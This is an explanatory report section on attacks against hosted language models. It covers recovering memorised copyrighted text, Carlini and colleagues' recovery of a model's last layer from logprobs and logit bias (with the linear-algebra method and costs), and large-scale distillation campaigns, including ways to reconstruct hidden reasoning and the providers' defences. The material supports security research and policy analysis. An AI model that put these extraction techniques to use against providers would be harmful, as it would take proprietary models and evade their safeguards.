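As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published in July 2025, after the training data of all four models ended, and recovered nothing. One later book is a weak control, for the same reasons that later texts are weak in general. But the evidence for membership doesn't depend on this control, because no model will produce 6,000 consecutive words of an existing novel by chance. For short passages, it is harder to rule out another source, because fans quote famous lines and other websites reprint news articles. A recovered passage therefore shows that its words were in the training data but not which copy the company used. Ahmed and colleagues claim membership only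 for the text they recovered, and for a whole book only where they recovered nearly all of it.

The novelist should not expect similar results. The researchers picked most of the books because an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorised them, but most attempts still recovered 10% or less. They recovered nothing of Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, one of the 13 books, from any of the four models, although it is in Books3, a pirated collection that many developers have used.

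A failure to recover a passage also wouldn't prove that the company hadn't trained on it. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first Harry Potter chapter, but the researchers recovered more when they restarted at each chapter. Nasr and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo with the beginnings of 1,000 passages that it had already reproduced, and it completed only 3.5% of them exactly.

Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat product, though the researchers don't say their report was the reason. When the 90 days ended, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

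### What courts have made of such evidence

Judges have so far paid more attention to what models produce than to membership scores. Ahmed and colleagues summarise two American rulings from 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Both found that training on books can be fair use, an exception to copyright, and noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their works. A German court ruled against OpenAI in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case about song lyrics in which simple prompts were enough to recover the text. It held that both the outputs and the memorised text inside the model can infringe copyright. OpenAI has appealed.

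The largest American case combines suits by *The New York Times*, other publishers and the Authors Guild against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked the judge in September 2026 to decide without a trial whether the training was fair use, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders in November.

OpenAI argues that reproduction is extremely rare. Its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' summary of the filing, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), Sag supports the company on fair use and argues that the court should judge a model by its outputs "under realistic conditions", a standard by which a passage obtained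 through a jailbreak would count for little.

One long passage is enough to prove that a company trained on a given article, however much effort it took to extract and however rarely the model reproduces it in ordinary conversations. That rate does matter for deciding how much harm the model does. The effort could matter for whether the model itself is legally a copy of the work. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to say it is only where the work is straightforward to extract, a result they consider unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases, and Cooper co-wrote the study on books.) If they are right, a canary could prove beyond reasonable doubt that a company used an article and still not help the publisher show that the model contains a copy of it.

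## Recovering one layer of OpenAI's models

Model extraction targets the model itself rather than its training data. Until 2024, researchers could recover exact weights only from small, simple networks, using methods that required changing inputs by tiny amounts and getting very precise outputs. A language model accepts only whole tokens, so its inputs can't be changed that finely.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (March 2024), recovered the last layer of two of OpenAI's hosted models for less than $20, with the company's permission. The models and the API options they used have since changed. The case still matters because OpenAI checked the results against the real weights, which almost never happens in tests of hosted models.

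### How the outputs reveal the model's width

Inside a language model, the text so far becomes a list of h numbers, the hidden vector. The length h is the model's width. The last layer turns the final hidden vector g into a list of logits z, one for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary, with a single matrix multiplication:

z = W g,

where W is a table of weights with l rows and h columns. In Meta's first LLaMA models, l is 32,000 and h is between 4,096 and 8,192, so a few thousand numbers determine 32,000 scores.

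Suppose a model has only four tokens and a width of 2. To get a token's logit, it multiplies each of the token's two weights by the matching number in the hidden vector and adds the results.

| Token | Weights | Prompt 1, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt 2, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt 3, hidden vector (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
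| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 10 |

An outsider sees only the twelve logits, not the weights or hidden vectors. The outputs for the first two prompts are not multiples of each other, but in every row the third logit is twice the second minus the first. This pattern would be unlikely if the four logits could vary freely. It occurs because every output is a combination of the same two columns of weights. The output for any further prompt would also be a combination of the first two outputs, so the outsider can conclude that h is 2.

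Each output is a point in a four-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one plane. Similarly, a real model's outputs lie in an h-dimensional subspace of an l-dimensional space. If Q is the table of collected outputs and H is the table of hidden vectors behind them, then Q = WH, and the number of independent outputs (the rank of Q) can't exceed h. It equals h if W and H both have rank h, which is very likely once the tester has collected outputs for more than h varied prompts.

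Because of rounding, a real output is never an exact combination of others. Researchers therefore compute the singular values of Q, which measure how far the outputs spread in each independent direction. Directions from the model have large values and those from rounding have tiny ones, so the width is the number of values before the sharpest drop.

### Why the weights have more than one solution

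The same outputs also reveal W, but only up to an unknown linear transformation. In the invented model, replace each token's weights (a, b) with (a, a + b) and each hidden vector (x, y) with (x − y, y). The logit used to be ax + by, and it is now

a(x − y) + (a + b)y = ax + by.

Token C's weights change from (1, 1) to (1, 2), but its logit for the first prompt is still 3. The earlier layers of a real model could also produce the altered hidden vectors, so no query can distinguish the two versions. Carlini and colleagues recover W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix, and they prove that outputs alone can't determine W exactly in common designs of the transformer, the standard type of language model.

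For the smallest LLaMA model, the unknown matrix has about 17 million entries and W has 131 million, so roughly an eighth of the information is missing. The relations between tokens are still recovered. For example, in both versions of the invented model, token C's weights are the sum of A's and B's.

### The two API options

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned complete lists of logits. Some APIs returned logprobs for the few most likely tokens, and some offered logit bias, which lets a customer add a number to a token's logit before the model chooses its next token. On its help page, OpenAI presents logit bias as a way to ban or favour particular tokens, for example to stop the model from following "Once upon a" with "time".

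Each option has ordinary uses, but together they let customers reconstruct the full list of logits from many partial answers. Anthropic did not offer logit bias, so this attack did not work on its models.

### Results on open models and on OpenAI's

Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on six open models, using complete logits and known weights. It found the exact width of three (4,096, 4,096 and 8,192) and was one too low for two others. For GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, it gave 757. The researchers found that this model's hidden vectors varied in only 757 directions at its default numerical precision. At higher precision all 768 appeared, but about a dozen contributed very little. The method therefore measures the width a model effectively uses, which can be less than its designed width.

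To check the recovered weights, the researchers found the h × h matrix that best maps them to the real ones, then measured the remaining error. This mapping can't make wrong weights look right, because each column of the matrix has only h adjustable numbers to fit l weights. The remaining error was 30 to 670 times smaller than the error of a randomly initialised layer.

They then tested five of OpenAI's models through the API.

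| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The recovered layers of ada and babbage matched the real ones about as closely as in the test on GPT-2. To protect the weights, the researchers did not run the full attack on the other three models, according to the notes to the paper's results, although one sentence in the paper says it worked on all five. The estimate of under $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo in the paper's summary is for the instruct version. The chat version would have cost four times as much.

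### A second team's estimate

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently reported the same weakness at about the same time in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers have often chosen powers of two, and that faulty outputs explained the excess. Errors can only add directions, so about 500 corrupted outputs would have been enough to account for the difference.

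The guess of 4,096 is plausible, but two of the four LLaMA widths (5,120 and 6,656) are not powers of two, and the measured range also includes 4,608, which is 9 × 512. Finlayson and colleagues also suggested that the model used about 7 billion parameters at a time, because most known models with a width of 4,096 do. That estimate loses its basis if the width is wrong. Nobody had confirmed the width they published. Carlini and colleagues knew the correct widths for the versions they tested and agreed not to publish them.

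Finlayson and colleagues also see the leak as useful to customers. Two models almost never share the same output space, so that space works as a fingerprint. In tests on Pythia, they could tell which training checkpoint had produced an output, even among neighbouring checkpoints. If a hosted model's logits change but its output space doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. A changed space suggests the provider retrained the last layer too. An auditor could use the same check to catch a company reselling an open model against its licence, although slight fine-tuning might defeat the check.

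### Permission, confirmation and disclosure

Carlini and colleagues asked OpenAI for permission before attempting the extraction. They chose the five models because they could not get permission for any other commercial ones. One of the fourteen authors worked at OpenAI, so the company's confirmation was not entirely independent, but OpenAI had little reason to falsely confirm a leak of its own weights.

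The researchers give the timeline on a web page with the same title as the paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on commercial APIs. They built a working version in November. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, along with several popular ones that were not. They then waited the customary 90 days. They published after Google changed its API and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024.

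They also deleted the data from the attack and, at OpenAI's request, kept the two GPT-3.5 widths secret. They published the widths of the other three models, which OpenAI had already deprecated.

This is a good procedure for other extraction tests to follow, but it has drawbacks. Readers have to take the GPT-3.5 results on trust. The researchers later devised a way to tell which of two common normalisation methods a model uses. It worked on ada and babbage, but they could not try it on GPT-3.5 because they had already deleted that data. They were also limited to models they had permission to test. The paper names Google's PaLM-2 as vulnerable but reports no extraction from it.

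Carlini and colleagues defend publishing the attack by arguing that the weakness exists whether or not they report it, and that malicious users would probably have found it too. Finlayson and colleagues found the same weakness within months of them, which supports this argument.

### How much one layer gives away

The last layer holds about 2% of the weights in the smallest LLaMA model and 0.4% in the largest. Carlini and colleagues write that there appear to be "no immediate practical consequences" of learning it. But the width gives a rough idea of a model's total size, which companies often keep secret. The layer might also help with some other attack, but they left that for future work.

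The attack probably could not be extended to the whole model, according to the paper's web page. The rank argument works because the last layer only multiplies and adds, so doubling the hidden vector doubles every logit. Earlier layers also contain nonlinear steps, for which doubling the input does not simply double the output, and even one such step breaks the argument.

An attacker may be able to learn the last layer more exactly, because companies often store weights in a compressed form that allows only a limited set of values. Of the infinitely many versions of W that fit the outputs, only one would consist entirely of allowed values. An attacker who found it would still have only one layer, and finding it is NP-hard in general, though particular cases may be easier.

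The researchers leave open whether such attacks threaten companies more than distillation does. Finlayson and colleagues are more confident that the leak does little harm, because they think knowing a model's width wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model.

### What the APIs return now

OpenAI and Google responded by limiting requests that combine logprobs with logit bias, but neither company removed the two options altogether. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) still described OpenAI's API as offering logit bias and the logprob of the most likely token. The paper used such information to reconstruct hidden prompts rather than weights. OpenAI's API reference listed both options in March 2026, but according to *Create chat completion*, support varies by model, especially among reasoning models.

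OpenAI's newest models offer less access to logprobs. *Using GPT-6* says that models in that family return logprobs only with reasoning turned off, which GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models says that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject requests to turn reasoning off, so under the same rule they would return no logprobs. In user tests posted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, several earlier models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned logprobs with reasoning off, though some requests for more than one alternative token failed.

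Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, by contrast, announced logprobs for Gemini models on its cloud platform, Vertex AI, covering both the chosen token and its top alternatives. But a developer's post, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reports that a newer Google interface leaves out the logprobs settings.

Nobody can repeat the original test on the same models. OpenAI had already deprecated ada and babbage when the paper appeared, and it scheduled the shutdown of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 for September 28, 2026.

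### Attempts since 2024

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, tried to learn a model's design without logit bias. They assume that the API returns only the logprob of each token the model actually generates, which they say is now the norm among commercial providers. (Google's offer on Vertex AI is more generous, and OpenAI's newest models appear to return even less.)

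Their method, NightVision, estimates a model's width by applying the rank argument to tokens that appear in the answers to many different prompts. It estimates the depth, or number of layers, from response times, which grow faster with input length in a deeper model. It then calculates the total number of parameters from the width and depth, assuming a typical design.

The researchers tested NightVision on 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, but not on any commercial service. Its width estimates were off by 23% on average. They were exactly right for 4 models and within 10% for 12. Rounding to multiples of 128 helped, because real widths are usually multiples of 128. For the larger models, with the full budget of queries, the average errors were about 40% for the width, 25% for the depth and 65% for the number of parameters. With an error of 65%, the estimate for a 10-billion-parameter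 model could be 3.5 or 16.5 billion.

NightVision is also very expensive. To get within 30% of the true width, it needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack. The median was about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. In 2024, recovering the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct cost $200.

Ellis and colleagues also describe a method by Li (2026) that needs only a model's text output. Li asks the model obscure factual questions and estimates its parameter count from how many it can answer, since a model needs more weights to store more facts. This could work even on services that return no logprobs, but it estimates only the model's size.

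*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) is limited to the layer that Carlini and colleagues recovered. It points out that the rank can overstate how much information the hidden vectors carry if the model first passes them through a narrower nonlinear step. It describes its contributions as modest. None of these methods recovers a second layer, and NightVision and Li's method recover no weights.

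### What the defences cost users

Limiting requests that combine logprobs with logit bias has little effect on customers, because they can still use each option separately. The attack remains possible, but Carlini and colleagues estimate that it is ten times cheaper with both options, so the limit might have raised the price of recovering gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's last layer from $2,000 to $20,000. A competitor could easily afford that, but would have little reason to pay it for one layer.

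Removing logit bias would have stopped every version of the attack known in 2024. But customers use logit bias to keep answers in a fixed format, block unwanted words and steer a model without fine-tuning it. If a list of banned tokens replaced it, customers could still block words but would lose the finer control.

Other defences keep both options but make the attack harder:

- Random noise in the logits hides the sharp drop in the singular values, but enough noise makes the model less useful. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the logits in the way a text watermark does, and it too has to show that the model remains usable.
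- A limit on logit-bias requests for each prompt would require the provider to keep a record of every customer's queries. To stop an attacker from using several accounts, it would have to pool those records, which creates a privacy risk.
- Software could look for suspicious patterns of queries, but attackers have often evaded such detectors in other settings.
- A provider could add fake dimensions to the last layer. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide instead of 768 without materially changing its predictions. This misleads an attacker about the width at almost no cost to customers.
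- A different design for the last layer, with a nonlinear step inside it, would defeat the rank argument itself. But it would make the model less efficient, and the provider would have to train a new one.

Strict limits can make an option nearly useless. In the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer using an early Gemini 1.5 model reached the daily cap on logprob requests after three calls and called the feature unusable.

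Of the defenses, withholding logprobs altogether affects the most people who have no interest in extraction. Google recommends logprobs for measuring confidence in classifications, for autocomplete and for checking answers based on retrieved documents. Auditors need them for most membership tests, for comparing a fine-tuned model with its base and for detecting unannounced changes. OpenAI's guide links its restriction on logprobs to reasoning and does not mention extraction, so the restriction may be unrelated to this attack.

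Finlayson and colleagues conclude that the benefits to customers outweigh the harm to providers and that the leak doesn't justify changing the APIs. They are probably right about the width and the last layer alone, since even the researchers who recovered the layer saw no immediate use for it. But a provider also has to consider that logprobs can help someone reconstruct a hidden prompt, and that they give a student model more to learn from than text alone.

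## Large-scale distillation of Claude and GPT models

A competitor that wants a hosted model's abilities can collect the model's answers and train its own model on them. This requires only ordinary text output, and one layer of the hosted model's weights would be of little use. American AI companies and the US government say that Chinese companies have distilled commercial models this way on a large scale since at least late 2024.

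The evidence here comes mostly from the providers' records of their own traffic, whereas in the earlier cases researchers ran the attack themselves and knew what they had done. A provider can see the requests it received and its model's answers, but not what the sender did with those answers.

### The campaigns Anthropic reported

In a February 2026 memo to US lawmakers, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026). Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

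| Laboratory | Exchanges | Share of the total | What the requests targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | about 79% | Coding by agents, use and coordination of tools |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | about 21% | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 1% | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions |

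The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy developer could easily reach. Anthropic says individual requests often looked harmless too. The campaigns were recognizable because they sent tens of thousands of similar requests, all aimed at the same narrow ability, from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

The number of exchanges is only a rough guide to how much the laboratories got. An agent may need a hundred exchanges for one programming task, so 13 million exchanges could be 130,000 tasks or several million.

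DeepSeek also used Claude as a reward model, which scores a student's attempts during reinforcement learning, by having it grade answers against a list of criteria. Laboratories can use a hosted model to invent practice tasks as well. A student trained with Claude's grades or tasks learns from its own attempts and may never be trained on an answer that Claude wrote. Searching the student's output for Claude's phrasing, or for a watermark in Claude's text, could therefore find nothing.

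### From traffic to a named laboratory

Anthropic observed the requests, their timing and the accounts' payment details. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, which is good evidence that one organisation controlled them.

Anthropic inferred which organisation was behind each campaign. It says it made each attribution "with high confidence", using IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It also says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. A court or an independent auditor could check these claims against the logs, but readers of Anthropic's announcement can't because it describes the matches without publishing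 the records.

The traffic's purpose also has to be inferred, and the evidence for it is strongest for MiniMax. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training, and the timing fitted its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A developer collecting training data would do that, but so would ordinary customers who wanted the newest model. Telling them apart matters because resellers had mixed some of the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

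Anthropic doesn't say when DeepSeek's traffic occurred or which DeepSeek model it was for. AI companies also query rivals' models to compare them with their own, and a large evaluation programme could produce 150,000 exchanges. The grading tasks and the requests for written-out reasoning look more like attempts to collect training data, but the traffic alone can't show that DeepSeek trained a model on the responses.

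How much the student models gained is even harder to establish. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but it gave no measurement. Measuring the gain would require a comparison model trained without Claude's outputs, and only the accused laboratory has the data and training method to make one. Anthropic also has a stake in the answer, because it supports US restrictions on chip exports to China and cites the campaigns as evidence that the restrictions work better than the Chinese models suggest.

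### The joint advisory and its dates

The White House repeated the accusation in a memorandum on April 23. The memorandum, quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), found that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale" campaigns. Anthropic discussed the subject again in a threat report on September 10.

The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a cybersecurity advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), as well as the three laboratories in Anthropic's February report. The agencies say that the six companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models over millions of exchanges, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

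The advisory accuses Moonshot of using data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3 and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi-K2, and Z.AI of having distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. StepFun allegedly used nine Claude and GPT models to improve the coding and agent functions of its Step 4 model.

According to the passage on DeepSeek, the company distilled data from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. These dates are a problem because DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Ten of the twelve source models can be matched by name to a release date.

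| Listed as a source for R1 and V3 | First available | After R1's first release | After July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | no | no |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | no | no |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | yes | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | spring 2025 | yes | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | yes | no |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | yes | no |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | yes | yes |
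| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | yes | yes |

(The other two, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names that OpenAI used for its models. The agencies may mean versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.)

Eight of the ten models came out too late to have contributed to the original R1 or V3. Three of those eight came out later than any reasonable reading of "mid-2025", so DeepSeek could not have distilled them through the public service in the stated period.

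The agencies may also have meant the later versions that DeepSeek released under the same names, including an updated R1 in May 2025 and versions of V3 until the end of that year. Most of the list would then be possible, but the campaign would have lasted longer than the agencies say. GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still all came out after the May update to R1. The most likely explanation is that somebody merged evidence about several DeepSeek models into one list. This doesn't refute the charge that DeepSeek distilled American models, but it means the list is not a reliable record of which data went into which model.

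In their advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. That figure comes from the technical report on the first V3, which appeared before eight of the listed sources existed, so those eight could not have contributed to that model. The query fees may also have been trivial. If each of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted returned 2,000 tokens, at an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, the bill would be $4,500. The larger omission would be what the American companies had spent to build the models that generated the answers.

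Other entries have smaller faults. The advisory lists Gemini 3 Pro as a source for MiniMax's M2, although MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use, so training on its output required no unauthorised access. MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write and analyse its own software. This may break Anthropic's rules because MiniMax is based in China, but it isn't distillation.

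### How much distillation explains

Sceptics and alarmed commentators mostly agree that distillation happened but disagree about how much of the Chinese laboratories' progress it accounts for. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they lock in new restrictions on AI models. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, takes the disclosures of February 2026 as proof that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". CNAS warns that Chinese developers lock in the gains from each generation of American models they distil, just as AI may be about to speed up AI research.

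Just Security's claim is modest and probably right, since it would be strange to collect millions of exchanges and not use them. But the claim would hold whether distillation explained a tenth of the progress or nine-tenths.

The volume of data is also inconclusive. If an exchange yields 1,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted come to 16 billion tokens, a small fraction of the trillions developers use to pretrain a commercial model. But developers use distilled answers mainly in later training, where datasets are much smaller and a few hundred thousand good examples can matter a great deal. Anthropic's count also leaves out other providers and any campaigns it didn't detect.

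The agencies' word "core" is the strongest claim in the dispute, with the weakest public evidence. They infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. How much the companies wanted the data is some evidence of its value, but a company may run a large, sophisticated campaign for a modest improvement if the data are cheap. DeepSeek, whose rise made distillation a political issue, accounted for about 1% of the traffic in Anthropic's report.

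### What a student gains from the full reasoning

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that competitors would want this reasoning because a student model trained on it learns how to break a problem into steps, which it would not learn from the answers alone. Providers have therefore stopped showing the reasoning in full. OpenAI has returned only summaries for its o-series reasoning models, and Anthropic did the same for Claude 4. In a later phase of its campaign, Moonshot tried to recover and reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

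OpenAI tested what this protects and described the work on November 20 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. It trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, using fine-tuning on examples and a small amount of reinforcement learning. Some students were given the exact reasoning and others high-level summaries. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that the students given the exact reasoning did better.

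This is more direct evidence of value than any traffic count, because the experimenter controls what the student sees. But the political debate is about a broader question. Suppose a student model solves 50% of a set of coding tasks before distillation, 60% after training on summaries and 65% after training on exact reasoning. A provider that hid the exact reasoning while still showing summaries would prevent only 5 of the 15 points gained, or a third.

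To measure the whole contribution of distillation, the experiment would need another student that practised on the same tasks without any of the target model's output. It would also have to account for length. Exact reasoning contains far more tokens than a summary, so a student trained on it gets more text from the same number of examples, which may explain some of its advantage.

### Whether extraction has fallen by 90 to 99%

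In February, Anthropic responded to the campaigns mostly by trying to detect them. It had built classifiers that look for patterns typical of distillation, and it tightened checks on educational, research and start-up accounts. By autumn it had also changed what customers can do with Claude's reasoning. On October 12, Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence suggested the amount of data distillers harvest had fallen by around 90 to 99%.

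A 90% fall leaves a tenth of the data and a 99% fall leaves a hundredth, so distillers may still be getting ten times as much at the low end of that range as at the high end. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower" than before, which is the same range but covers only reasoning. Distillers could lose nearly all the reasoning and still collect final answers, which a student model can also learn from.

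A more basic difficulty is that Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. Suppose that distillers took 1,000 units of data before the new defences and the provider detected 800 of them. Afterwards they take 200 and the provider detects 40. The detected amount has fallen by 95% and the real amount by 80%. In general,

real fall = 1 − (D₂/D₁) × (s₁/s₂),

where D₁ and D₂ are the amounts detected before and after, and s₁ and s₂ are the shares of all extraction that the provider detects in each period. In the example s drops from 80% to 20%. If it had dropped to 4%, the same 95% fall in detected data would mean no real fall at all.

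The value of s is likely to drop, because distillers who keep using methods the provider knows about lose their accounts, and those who remain tend to be the ones it can't see. A change that makes extraction technically harder for everyone has less of this problem than a ban on known accounts, because it also affects distillers nobody has noticed. Anthropic's new restrictions on reasoning are partly a change of this kind, so a large real reduction is plausible, though this doesn't confirm the figure.

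Providers have several ways to estimate what they miss:

- Staff or contractors can run a simulated campaign. The provider then knows exactly how much they extracted and can check how much its detectors found.
- People can review a random sample of the traffic that no detector flagged. This needs a very large sample if distillation is rare.
- Two independent detection methods can be compared. If one finds 400 distilling accounts, the other finds 300 and 200 are on both lists, then the second method found half of the first one's accounts. If it finds half of all such accounts, there are about 600. The estimate will be too low if the accounts that escape one method also tend to escape the other.
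- A provider can put a statistical watermark in its outputs and look for traces of it in models that competitors release later. This tests the student directly, but the trace may be too faint if the distilled text is a small part of the training data.

OpenAI tested part of its defences with simulated attacks. In its internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei. Because the testers knew about every attempt, undetected extraction can't distort these rates. But the rates cover only the attacks in OpenAI's test set, and a distiller who knows about the new defence will look for other attacks. The rates also come from two different models, so they don't separate the effect of the new model's training from that of the safeguards around it.

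Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about such a defence means little unless it specifies how many queries the attacker can make, how many different prompts the attacker has, and which features of the service are available. Defences against other attacks on AI have repeatedly looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically for them. Unlike Anthropic's defence, the kind they studied degrades the text itself, but the point applies equally to a percentage measured on last summer's distillers. Libon and colleagues also warn that companies and lawmakers may come to rely on a defence that protects less than its makers think.

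### What a false positive rate of 0.1% means

Anthropic says its safeguards have a false positive rate below 0.1%, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026). The company compares their robustness with that of Claude's safeguards against helping to make biological weapons, and says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation.

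The meaning of 0.1% depends on what the company counts. If it counts accounts, it flags up to one honest customer in a thousand. If it counts requests, a service with a billion legitimate requests a day could wrongly block a million of them, and a developer who sends 10,000 requests a day could expect up to ten to be wrongly blocked.

As with membership tests, the share of flags that are correct also depends on how common the target is. If a detector catches 90% of distillers' requests at this false positive rate, about 8% of its flags are correct when 100 requests in a million come from distillers, and about 90% are correct when 10,000 do. Even in the first case, a provider would be right much more than 8% of the time if it combined evidence from many requests before banning an account.

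Outsiders can't verify the rate, because they don't know which flagged users were innocent. Banned customers can appeal, but many will leave instead, and distillers will also claim to be innocent.

### What the defences cost legitimate developers

The clearest drawbacks come from a restriction that Anthropic calls preserved thinking. When Claude reasons before it answers, the API returns the reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block". The developer can't read the block but sends it back with the next message so that Claude can build on its earlier work. The newest models accept a block only if everything before it in the conversation is unchanged. Anthropic's support page *Preserved thinking* explains that distillers had commonly altered earlier parts of conversations to extract the reasoning, but that such changes also have legitimate uses.

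Honest developers often make these changes. A program that runs Claude for hours may summarise old messages to save space, insert reminders or give the model different tools halfway through. On the affected models, a request with such changes now returns an error. The developer can have the blocks dropped, but Claude then continues without its earlier reasoning, and Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of output tokens, which the customer pays for. Anthropic has introduced its own features for summarising conversations and changing the available tools, both in beta at the time of the announcement.

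Private data can also be harder to remove. According to the developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, a developer who deletes a password or somebody's personal data from a conversation must delete every later thinking block too. Reasoning may be lost when a program switches between models. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, can't read the blocks that Claude Fable 5.1 produced, although Fable can use them again when the program switches back.

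Anthropic limited the disruption by starting with new accounts, where it sees the most abuse. The rule covers only accounts created since August 31, 2026 for four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, but it covers all accounts for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own applications don't have to do anything. Some developers may save money, because the API can reuse more of its earlier processing when a conversation stays the same. On several models, only the account that created a thinking block, or a linked account, can use it, which helps protect private information in a leaked transcript.

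OpenAI has introduced a similar rule. If somebody edits an earlier message, its API drops the reasoning that followed. O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent has gone wrong and is about to do damage. This is a serious objection to hiding reasoning, but it has less force against the new rule. OpenAI was already giving customers summaries instead of the exact text, and customers who relied on leaked reasoning to supervise an agent were using a method that could easily stop working.

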